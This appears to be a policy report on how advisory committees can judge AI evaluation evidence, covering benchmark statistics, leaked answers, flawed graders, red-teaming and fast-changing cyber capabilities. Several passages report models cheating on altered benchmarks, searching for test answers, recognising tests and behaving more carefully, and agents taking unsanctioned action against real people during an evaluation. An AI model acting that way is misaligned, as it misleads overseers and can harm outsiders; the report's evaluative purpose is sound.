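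Suppose a second model scores 83% on a different 500 questions, with a standard error of 1.7 points. The standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.7²), or about 2.5 points, so the margin of error is almost 5 points. The second model might be nearly 8 points better than the first or 2 points worse. An agency that paid extra for it on this evidence could be paying for a difference due to chance.

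In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends giving both models the same questions, because a hard set then lowers both scores. If the models' results on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on the 3-point gap shrinks to about 3.4 points. That is still larger than the gap, but 1,000 shared questions would reduce it to 2.4 points.

Some of the noise comes from the model. *evalci* (2026), a paper on statistical software, warns that the scores from two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Testers can ask each question several times and average the results. In Miller's example, getting four answers per question halves the variance (the square of the standard error), but repetition can remove at most two-thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

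Rankings of many models need further care. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions. Claims that one model beat another held up only when the analysis matched results question by question and allowed for the number of comparisons. Six models make 15 pairs, so even if all six were equally good, testing every pair at the usual 5% level would produce an average of three false differences in every four such studies.

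Published benchmarks often leave out the information readers need for these calculations. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A committee can ask a company for the number of questions and the standard error, both of which take almost no effort to supply.

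### Related questions and hostile users

These formulas hold only for independent questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several answers wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. A company that reaches 3,000 trials without a failure by rewording 100 questions 30 times may have evidence for a bound on the failure rate closer to 3 in 100 than to 1 in 1,000.

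The test questions must also represent the ones people will ask. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of research on 22 models and three benchmarks, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second. An agency buying a chatbot needs the second measure, which helps only if the benchmark's questions resemble those the agency's users will ask.

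Hostile users violate the assumption that questions are random. If one phrase in a million makes a chatbot reveal private data, a random test of 3,000 questions would almost certainly miss it, and ordinary users might hardly ever type it. But an attacker who discovers the phrase can use it every time and publish it for others. The failure rate then depends on what attackers know, so a test with random questions cannot establish an upper limit on it.

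### Whether a benchmark measures the harm

A precise score is of little use if the benchmark measures the wrong thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If two benchmarks measure the same quality, models that do well on one should do well on the other. But the correlation between safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias or refusal, was often weak and sometimes negative. The researchers caution that this need not mean the benchmarks are bad, since bias may be several different things. Even so, a good result on one bias benchmark gives a buyer only weak evidence about another kind of bias.

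In one question from BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model. A company could therefore improve its model's reasoning, report a better bias score, and still sell a model that treats job applicants unfairly.

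Much of the difficulty starts with definitions. In the review by Bean and colleagues, almost half of the benchmarks that defined what they measured used a contested definition. Contested definitions were common for qualities such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of all the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. This limitation adds to the neglect of users and social effects reflected in the National AI Advisory Committee's 86% figure.

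### Leaked answers

Developers train models on huge amounts of public text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, is a well-documented case. OpenAI released it in 2024 and later stopped reporting scores on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the decision. OpenAI's researchers had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. For some problems, every model could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem. The experiment shows that answers leaked, but not how much the leak raised each model's score.

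Models can also look up answers during a test. NIST found that models had searched the internet for solutions to Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. In at least 0.3% of the test logs, a model succeeded by cheating. This hardly changes an average score, but it could matter a great deal when a finding about dangerous hacking skills depends on one or two successes at the hardest tasks.

Secret questions reduce the first problem. In July 2026, NIST began a program that tests models on data developers cannot see and lets outside researchers contribute datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. But fewer people can check a secret test for mistakes.

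### Graders that make mistakes

Mistakes in benchmarks are common enough to matter. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One automated check accepted only solutions that used a particular function name that was not in the problem description. Because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had not solved consistently, the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 or so flawed problems make up 16% of the full 500, enough to distort comparisons between top models.

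OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Scores had by then reached 80.3%, which is possible only if a model passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those tasks had checks too weak to catch an incomplete fix, so bad grading can raise scores as well as lower them.

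Testers often use another AI model to grade written answers. The choice of grader and the wording of its instructions affect the score, but the usual margin of error accounts for neither. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that in applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. A reported margin of 2 points should therefore have been about 4 to 7. Adding questions does not solve this, because the same grader keeps making the same kinds of mistake. Messing recommends a small pilot to estimate the error and identify which changes would reduce it most.

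A test that finds no failures is also weaker evidence if the grader misses some harmful answers. If the grader notices only 80% of them, 3,000 trials without a detected failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of 1.25 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. People have to estimate the 80% by checking a sample of answers, and their estimate has its own margin of error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a method by Feng and colleagues for calibrating an imperfect AI grader when certifying that a failure rate is below a limit.

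### Prompts and tools

A test's instructions can change which model seems better. Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with those from HELM, an earlier evaluation project. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten shared benchmarks, but only 0.25 on four others where models had to write an answer that exactly matched a label. This is probably because HELM put worked examples in its prompts and Desai and colleagues did not, so some models may have lost marks for the format of their answers. Both figures are rough because only three models appeared in both projects, but the researchers still dropped the four benchmarks from their main analysis.

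A model's score also depends on the tools it can use. NIST cites an experiment in which a model's performance fell by about 15%, apparently after researchers blocked a website that hosted many benchmarks. A score therefore describes a model together with its instructions, tools, safeguards and the number of attempts it is allowed. Which combination to test depends on the decision the test will inform. To judge whether criminals could misuse a model, testers should give it the best tools and instructions they can, because a determined criminal will do the same. If they are checking the accuracy of a benefits chatbot, they should test it exactly as claimants will use it.

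### Models that recognise a test

A model may notice clues that it is in a test, such as invented names or unusually tidy instructions. If it then behaves more carefully than usual, the test makes it look safer than it is. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, for example, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning on one problem that "Hidden tests will check new behavior." This shows that a model can recognise an obvious coding test, but not how often this happens or whether GPT-5.2 would have done worse work for a real customer.

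The evidence that models exploit tests is stronger. NIST describes an experiment in which a team from Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon altered well-known benchmarks so that a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. Exploiting a test is different from behaving well because one is being tested, but both make the score a poor guide to behaviour in ordinary use.

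A clean result could be much weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves safely when it does. Only 300 of 3,000 clean trials then provide any evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Testers rarely know the real percentage, but they can compare the model's behaviour on artificial and realistic tasks. A large difference would be a warning. A small difference is less informative, since the model may have recognised both kinds of task as tests. Records of real use help because they don't depend on testers imitating it convincingly.

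### What red-teaming adds

Red-teamers look for inputs that a random sample is likely to miss. When they find one, the developer can reproduce the fault, fix it and add the attack to later tests. Red-teamers can also discover harms that nobody thought to measure. NIST's ARIA program combines model tests with red-teaming and field tests partly for this reason, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

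A red team's results don't show how often a system will fail in use, because the attacks are not a random sample of what users will type or what attackers will try. If a team tries 2,000 attacks and all of them fail, the 3/n rule can't be used to report a failure rate below 1.5 in 1,000. Many of the attacks may be variations on one idea, and the next attacker may have a different one. If 40 of the 2,000 work, the 2% describes that team's list of attacks and could be far from the rate in real use.

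Two teams that test a system separately can give a rough idea of how many faults remain. Suppose the first finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, and five of these are found by both. A method that biologists use to count wild animals gives an estimated total of 20 × 15 / 5 = 60 faults. The teams have found 30 of them, so about 30 remain. The method assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. In practice both teams probably find the easy ones, so the true total is likely to be higher. The estimate does not measure how often users will encounter the remaining faults, but so little overlap would be a good reason to keep looking.

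### What different kinds of access reveal

Some questions cannot be answered by more testing of the public product. The table compares three sources of evidence, which assessors can combine.

| Source | What it can show | What it can leave uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public access | How often the product fails; whether known attacks work | Why it fails; whether the model had seen the test questions |
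| Deeper model access | What the model can do without its safeguards; how it behaves after further training; signs in its internal activity | What happened during development; how customers use it |
| Company documents | Contents of the training data; past incidents; the company's own test results | Whether the records are complete and the tests were sound |

For example, a public chatbot might refuse 100 requests for help with a dangerous experiment. The underlying model may be unable to help, or it may be able to help but a separate filter blocks its answers. If someone steals the model, the filter offers no protection. More refusals from the public version would not show which explanation is right, but testers who can switch off the filter can find out.

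Company documents are better for investigating whether test questions leaked into the training data, because the company can search that data for them. They are weaker evidence of safety when the company chooses which results to show. A company that ran 20 tests and handed over the best five could describe those five truthfully and still mislead a committee. Assessors should ask for a list of all the tests the company ran, including those it abandoned.

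Legal and commercial obstacles often prevent deeper access. ExecutiveGov reported that the US testing center is working with OpenMined, a privacy technology group, on methods for testing when a company cannot share its model or data, or when the testers cannot share their benchmark. Such methods could protect secrets on both sides, but they would not oblige a company to take part.

### The SAFE project

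An international group of experts considered many of these problems in the Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE) project. The project belonged to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a body of governments and outside experts that partnered with the OECD in 2024. According to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *SAFE Project*, the center opened applications to about 400 experts and selected 18. They met seven times as a working group and finished their work at the end of 2024. Their reports were published in 2025 with a notice that GPAI and OECD members had not approved them, so the conclusions are the experts' own.

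One strand of the project mapped AI risks and possible safeguards. *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape* (Hodes and Corruble, 2025) describes how researchers reviewed publications, sorted risks and safeguards into categories, and wrote a standard article on each. The resulting database covers eight areas, from discrimination to loss of control, according to *AI safety solutions mapping*. It can help an official find out what methods exist and who is developing them, but the official still needs test results to know whether a method works on a particular system. The project planned to identify safeguards, assess their effectiveness, and then present solutions to governments, and a catalogue mainly accomplishes the first step.

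The other strand covered technical validation and data governance. Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models*, reviewed several national AI safety institutes and found large differences. Britain's institute had hired technical staff to test advanced models and got access to one before its release in January 2024. Japan's had published guides to evaluation and red-teaming, while Spain's supervisory agency could inspect systems and impose penalties. The US center relied on annual budgets and companies' cooperation, and the experts worried that its need to work closely with industry might lead it to put commercial interests first. They also warned that a purely technical assessment could give false assurance about a system that people use in a social setting.

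The review shows why readers should check what a test left out. The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four areas: biology, hacking, software development and the strength of its safeguards. Their joint test of OpenAI's o1 covered only the first three, and Cortés and colleagues noted that the institutes did not explain why. A reader who saw no problems reported with o1's safeguards could easily have assumed that they had passed.

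The experts considered these early tests successful but pointed out that the tests depended on companies' willingness to share models, which competition could reduce. They also feared that companies might cooperate only with institutes in their own countries or where the law required it. This is a good argument for legal powers of access like the European Commission's.

The experts described five methods for validating a model: studying its internal mechanisms, auditing its data and training, measuring the quality of its output, investigating its failures, and attacking it. The combination is sensible because the methods draw on all three kinds of access. However, the experts found that developers chose their own uncertified techniques. Some institutes also kept the details of theirs secret so that nobody could game them, which has the same drawback as keeping questions secret.

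Their most practical recommendation was to borrow measures from engineering, such as the average time between failures, and to include operators' mistakes. A chatbot that holds 5,000 conversations a day and fails in one of every 1,000 fails about once every five hours, which officials can picture more easily than a rate of 0.1%. But this average assumes fairly steady use, and a single published jailbreak could turn five failures a day into hundreds.

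The group's eight recommendations also covered content radicalization and the protection of human creativity. None specified how many trials a developer should run, how accurate a grader should be, or which of the five methods a small agency should try first.

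## Advising on systems that change during the study

A test result describes a system on the day of the test, but a committee may take months to turn results into advice. In that time the developer may release a new model or update the old one without announcing it. The organisation that runs the system may connect it to new tools, and people may start using it for other purposes. A committee therefore has to judge how soon its evidence will go out of date and plan for that.

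### Four kinds of change

The four changes differ in who notices them first and in how much of the old evidence they affect. The table illustrates each change using the food-assistance chatbot from earlier sections.

| Change | Example | Who knows first | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | The vendor replaces version 3 with version 4 | Everyone, from the announcement | Everything |
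| Silent update | The developer adjusts version 3 but keeps its name | The developer | A small sample every week, and everything if the results shift |
| New tools or instructions | The agency lets the chatbot look up claimants' files | The agency | Privacy, resistance to attack, and any answers that use the files |
| New use | Claimants start asking about immigration status | Staff who read the chat logs | The new subject |

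Silent updates are hard to document because nobody announces them. The nearest well-measured case is a model that changed but kept its name. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model) succeeded in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

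With so few attempts, a gap of that size would often arise by chance. But the newer checkpoint also finished a second simulation, of an industrial control system, which no earlier model had finished. AISI knew it was testing a new checkpoint, whereas a customer who sees only the name "Mythos Preview" might assume the April results still apply.

Tools and instructions can matter as much as the model. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes companies that build a "scaffold" around an ordinary model, using prompts and tools to lead it through a long research process. These systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander estimates that general models are about six months behind them, which suggests that a good scaffold improves forecasting about as much as half a year of progress in the underlying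 models. A committee that tested only the plain model would underestimate what users could already do with added tools and instructions.

A system's behaviour also depends on the safeguards around its model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products use the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A test of Fable's refusals would therefore reveal little about what an approved user of Mythos could do.

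People can start using a system for a new purpose without any technical change to it, so the agency can't detect new uses from the version number and has to look at what people ask the system.

### The first weeks of a 120-day study

The President's science council has to study AI risk for the Super Intelligence Force while companies replace the models it is studying. The task force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027 if they run from the adoption of its charter on 15 October 2026, as Gold counts them. If they run from 4 October, when President Trump announced the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), they end on 1 February.

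| Date in 2026 | Day | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November | 25 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 17 November | 33 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
| 18 November | 34 | Google's Gemini 4 Neon |
| 1 December | 47 | Amazon's Ergo |

*OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (Riley, 2026) gives the date of the OpenAI release, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's. Four large companies had thus released new models before 40% of the term was over. Evidence the council gathered in October would have described Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out only in September.

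Even a review of the right model can miss late changes to it. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early testers had complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops and abandoned tasks too soon. OpenAI believed that some testers had missed last-minute improvements. This explanation suits OpenAI, but a reader could check it only if the testers had recorded exactly which version they used.

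Ergo presents a different problem because anyone can download its weights. Amazon cannot change a copy that an agency runs itself, so the agency's test results stay valid as long as it leaves the copy and the system around it alone, but this also means Amazon cannot repair the copy.

The National AI Advisory Committee worked faster than the task force plans to, partly because it ran no tests. It held its hearing on AI safety on 5 March 2024 and published findings in May, 57 to 87 days later. Its main finding, that safety depends on how and where people use a system, has aged well because it does not describe any particular model. The committee's figure for the share of evaluations that tested only capabilities came from an October 2023 paper, so it was about seven months old at publication.

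### Forecasts that fell behind

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of AI forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened. One was for FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems with known answers. In August 2025, Todd expected models to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

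Between those two dates, the score rose 54 points in about nine months, or about six points a month. At that rate, a score that a committee quoted at the start of a 120-day study would be about 24 points out of date by the end. The benchmark also became less useful for comparing the best models, because once they score 94%, a better model can score at most six points higher.

Forecasts about programming and mathematics also underestimated progress. Todd had predicted that models would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they reached 53% a year before that. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd writes that an AI system seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation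 could take several years.

These results are unwelcome for advisory committees, which rely on expert judgement when they have no direct evidence. A statement that models will not be able to do something for several years should carry little weight if it rests only on a survey of experts. But forecasters predicted AI's effects on society better than its capabilities. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. This suggests that a committee's findings about how organisations adopt AI may stay accurate longer than its findings about what models can do.

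Todd's review is a limited measure of pace. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and some of the early ones were informal. Only two of the five formal forecasts missed their stated range, and both predicted much slower progress than occurred.

### British cyber tests from April to December

AISI's simulated networks give a more direct measure, because the same team built the tests and ran the models. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete its 32-step test, The Last Ones. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that an OpenAI model then became the second to finish The Last Ones.

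That network was weakly defended, so AISI built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results for the hardest one, which has stronger security controls and no planted way in.

| Model | Network | Full successes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
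| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper to run than GPT-6 Astra. Its median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older model (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

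The results are strong, but AISI obtained them under specific conditions. It switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. Twelve successes in 12 runs are also consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%. Even so, in about eight months the best result improved from occasional success against a weak network to success in every completed run against a hardened one.

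AISI's wording in April shows how to write a finding that stays true. AISI wrote that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, and that it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Both statements are still true of that model. A statement that AI systems could not break into well-defended networks would have been wrong by December.

Estimates of how fast AI capabilities are improving have also gone out of date. AISI rates cyber tasks by how long they take a human expert, and tracks the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a 120-day study, the tasks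 that models can complete would become about 40% longer at the first rate and about 80% longer at the second.

### A named version and an expiry date

The simplest precaution is to state which version of a system each conclusion applies to. The Mythos Preview case suggests that a product name alone is too vague, so a committee should also record the checkpoint or date, the tools, the safeguards and the computing budget. The budget matters because AISI has found that raising the usual limits changes a model's measured abilities. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

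A conclusion limited to the version tested is accurate but narrow. A careful report on Fable 5.1 is of little help to an official who wants to know about Fable 5.2. The committee can explain which parts of its reasoning probably apply to the newer version. For example, if testers found that a hospital's staff ignored warnings from an AI system, a better model probably won't fix that by itself.

A committee can also give its findings an expiry date. US law already puts a two-year limit on most advisory committees, but not on what they conclude. For a capability that grows at a fairly steady rate, a simple formula gives a starting point:

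time until the conclusion may fail = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(level that would change the decision ÷ present level)

Suppose models can reliably complete cyber tasks that take an expert two hours, and an agency would change its security rules if they could complete eight-hour tasks. Task length would have to double twice, which would take 16 months at the doubling time AISI estimated in November 2025, but 9.4 months at the one it estimated in February 2026. Because the estimate nearly halved in three months, and later models improved faster still, the committee would be wise to have its advice expire after four or five months.

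Findings about the best closed models may need a second date, for when open models are expected to catch up. A company can restrict access to its own model, but not to an equally capable model with downloadable weights. In July 2026, AISI reported that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Advice that relies on a company's ability to block dangerous requests could therefore become less useful within half a year, even if the company's product never changes.

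If advice expires and nobody has time to repeat the work, the agency may be left with no valid advice or may keep using the expired findings. The committee should state in advance what the agency will do when the advice expires. For a benefits chatbot, the agency might keep it running and have caseworkers check more of its answers. For a system that controls a power grid, the agency might return control to human operators until the system has been tested again.

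### When to test again

With retest triggers, a system is tested again after specified events instead of on a fixed schedule. Sensible triggers include a new model, access to new data or tools, a new group of users, and a serious incident. They are similar to the change plans that the FDA accepts for medical devices, except that a committee would be writing them for products it doesn't regulate.

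A trigger works only if someone notices the event, and many commercial services are designed to update silently. The benefits agency can watch for these updates with a small weekly test. Suppose its chatbot normally gets one answer in 100 wrong. Each week the agency asks 200 fresh questions and raises an alarm if six or more answers are wrong. If an update pushes the error rate to 3%, the test has a 56% chance of catching it in the first week and a 91% chance within three weeks. False alarms would occur about once in 60 weeks. A small agency could afford this test, although it would miss a fault that affects only unusual questions.

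Full retests are expensive, and an agency that used models from all four companies in the table of releases would have had to run four in just over three weeks. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps running an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. Such tools could save a lot of money, but someone must still decide which changes are large enough to justify a new test. The committee is well placed to decide this when it writes the original advice, because its members know which assumptions their conclusion depends on.

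### Advice on procedures

A committee can also recommend a way of testing and leave out the scores, so that its advice remains just as useful when the models change. The National AI Advisory Committee did this in its checklist for police tools, which advises departments to compare a tool's results with what officers would achieve without it.

Procedures also go out of date, but more slowly. In 2024 AISI described a common method for quick assessments in which testers put hundreds of questions to a model and scored the answers automatically. By 2026 its main cyber tests involved models that acted on their own for hours, and in July it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. During one routine evaluation, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and later described how it had changed the security of its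 test environment. A committee that recommended the 2024 method would have had no reason to mention containment, so its advice would now lack an important safety precaution.

Advice that covers only procedures, like NIST's framework, leaves the agency to decide how good a result has to be. A committee could recommend a lasting procedure with a provisional error limit, such as one wrong answer in 100, and review the limit more often than the procedure.

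### Interim reports

The International AI Safety Report, a review of research by an international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, has used interim reporting from the start. AISI, which coordinated the work, published an interim version in May 2024, and the first full report followed in January 2025. The group reasoned that the field was moving too fast for a yearly report to keep up, so in October and November 2025 it issued two shorter "key updates", one on capabilities and their implications for risk, the other on technical safeguards.

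Because the updates are split by subject, an official who relied on the January chapter about capabilities could see in October that it needed revision without comparing two long reports. But readers may quote a short update without the qualifications in the full report.

Testing institutes also publish provisional results. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported joint British and American tests in which the Chinese model trailed the leading closed American models. Officials can see from the label "preliminary" that the assessment may change, and from the published error bars how uncertain it was. A committee could likewise mark each interim finding as new, revised or withdrawn, so that readers don't have to guess whether an earlier finding still stands when it isn't mentioned.

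### A standing team of testers

Britain chose a more expensive solution. In 2023 its government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, an internal team to study the most advanced models, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that November. AISI had a technical team of more than 30 researchers by May 2024 and had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025.

For the Zero Energy test, OpenAI gave AISI early access to GPT-6.2 Astra. The tests took four days, ending on 13 November, and AISI published the results 18 days later, on 1 December. AISI could work this fast because the network, software and staff were already in place. A committee that had to hire testers, negotiate access to a model and write its own tasks would probably have finished months after the model's release.

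AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, which is longer than the Super Intelligence Force's entire term. The US science council could not have commissioned a similar test in October and received results before February, so it has to depend on tests that others began earlier. The network's first use also showed that it was too easy for the models it was meant to measure. A standing team can repeat an existing test quickly, but it still has to guess, months ahead, how hard the next one should be.

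A committee and a standing team could divide the work. The team would supply current results up to the day of the committee's vote. The committee would judge what those results mean for hospitals, schools or benefits offices, which a cyber laboratory is not equipped to do.

### The case against haste

Quick advice usually rests on less evidence. Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and an agency might reasonably make a different decision at 7% than at 65%. More attempts would narrow the range but take time. Some evidence cannot be hurried, such as a six-month study of whether a therapy chatbot makes its users dependent.

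Working quickly also leaves less time for public comment. If the science council allowed 30 days for comments and two weeks to consider them, it would have 76 of the task force's 120 days left to gather evidence, hold hearings and write. It might shorten the comment period or drop it, and a shorter period would hurt small charities more than large companies. A hurried committee is also likely to rely more on the developers, because they have test results before anyone else. And if it issues a warning and soon withdraws it, officials may take the next one less seriously.

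Late advice also has drawbacks. Officials approve systems and sign contracts whether or not the committee has finished, and people use the systems in the meantime. Waiting may not produce better evidence about the current model either, since the extra months may go into perfecting a study of an old one.

OpenAI acted on incomplete evidence before it released Astra. Preliminary tests had not shown that the model reached "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in the company's framework, but OpenAI wrote that it could not rule this out. It therefore expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls without waiting for a firm answer. AISI's December results later supported the higher rating. One case cannot show how often such early warnings are right, but here the precaution would have been a small burden compared with the damage from an unprotected release.

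How long a committee should wait depends largely on how easily the government could reverse the decision. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. If the tests exaggerated the danger, a hospital that followed this advice will have used some staff time and probably improved its security anyway. A recommendation to ban a class of models, or to stop testing one, would be much harder to undo, so a committee should wait for more trials and a proper comment period before making it.

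## Who sits on these bodies and whether governments act on their advice

Even timely, well-evidenced advice is of little use if committee members favour their employers or officials ignore it. The US National AI Advisory Committee is the easiest body to check for both problems because it published its members' employers and its own account of which advice the government adopted.

### Who the committee's members worked for

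NAIAC listed 23 members in May 2024. The table puts each member in one group, based on the employer or organisation listed beside their name. Any business counts as a company, whether or not it builds AI models. Trade associations count separately from companies.

| Type of employer | Members | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 11 | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Credo AI, DataRobot, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, Salesforce, SAS, Vera |
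| University | 6 | Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Ohio State, Rice, Stanford, UC San Diego |
| Nonprofit | 4 | AIandYou, Benefits Data Trust, Data & Society, EqualAI |
| Trade association | 1 | BSA, which represents software companies |
| Labour organisation | 1 | AFL-CIO Technology Institute |

Company employees made up 48% of the committee, or 52% if the head of BSA counts as industry. A quorum is 12 of the 23 members when nobody has a conflict of interest, so the 12 industry members, including the head of BSA, could have held a valid meeting by themselves, but the other 11 could not. The industry members did not necessarily vote together. For example, the committee approved its advice on testing police AI unanimously.

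The companies also had different interests. Credo AI sells software for governing AI systems, so it could gain from strict testing rules that would cost Google or Anthropic money. Counting members by employer also misses some ties, since a professor may own shares in an AI company or consult for one.

The committee's witnesses, who do not draft or vote, came from a wider range of organisations. In June 2023 it heard 27 speakers at four briefings, all from civil rights groups, unions and other nonprofits. At the March 2024 hearing on AI safety, two of the 15 speakers worked for AI developers and another ran an association of AI developers.

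### Should company employees be members?

The main argument for including industry members is that they know things outsiders don't. Someone who has run safety tests at a developer can tell the other members whether a proposed test is practical, what records companies keep and which published results look too good. Companies may also cooperate more readily with a committee that includes people they trust. They don't always want weaker oversight, either. OpenAI urged policymakers to give the federal testing centre more money and support, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

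The argument against appointing these members is that they help write advice about their own employers. They can influence it without saying anything false, for example by describing a demanding test as impractical or by favoring a voluntary commitment over a legal duty. In October 2023 the committee recommended that companies extend their voluntary safety commitments to older models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had all made those commitments, and each had an executive on the committee. The advice may have been the most that the White House could achieve without a new law, but readers cannot tell whether a committee without those executives would have asked for more.

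A committee can get much of the benefit of company experts' knowledge by inviting them to testify and answer questions, without giving them a vote. The bodies in this report have taken different approaches to involving these experts.

| Body | Role of company employees | Remaining risk to independence |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Advisory Committee | Full members | They help shape advice on their employers' products |
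| NIST's generative AI working group | Volunteers, like everyone else | Large companies can spare more staff time |
| US President's science council | Full members, including the heads of Nvidia and Meta | They may assess risks from their own products |
| FDA's digital health committee | One industry representative, apart from the voting members | Some invited speakers have business interests |
| Australia's federal review committee | None, because all six members are officials | They review projects from their own government |
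| EU's Scientific Panel | Cannot join if the work could affect their independence | The Commission chooses members and assigns much of their work |

The FDA's arrangement seems the best of these for a committee that needs industry knowledge, because everyone can hear the companies' view and see who is giving it. The last two rows show that a committee can exclude companies and still depend on the government it advises.

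### The testing centre and the White House

Dependence on the government is also the issue at CAISSI, the federal centre that tests AI models. Advisory committees rarely run tests themselves, so any pressure on the centre could affect the evidence they receive. The Associated Press's November 2026 story on the centre's informal reporting to a White House office relied on two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

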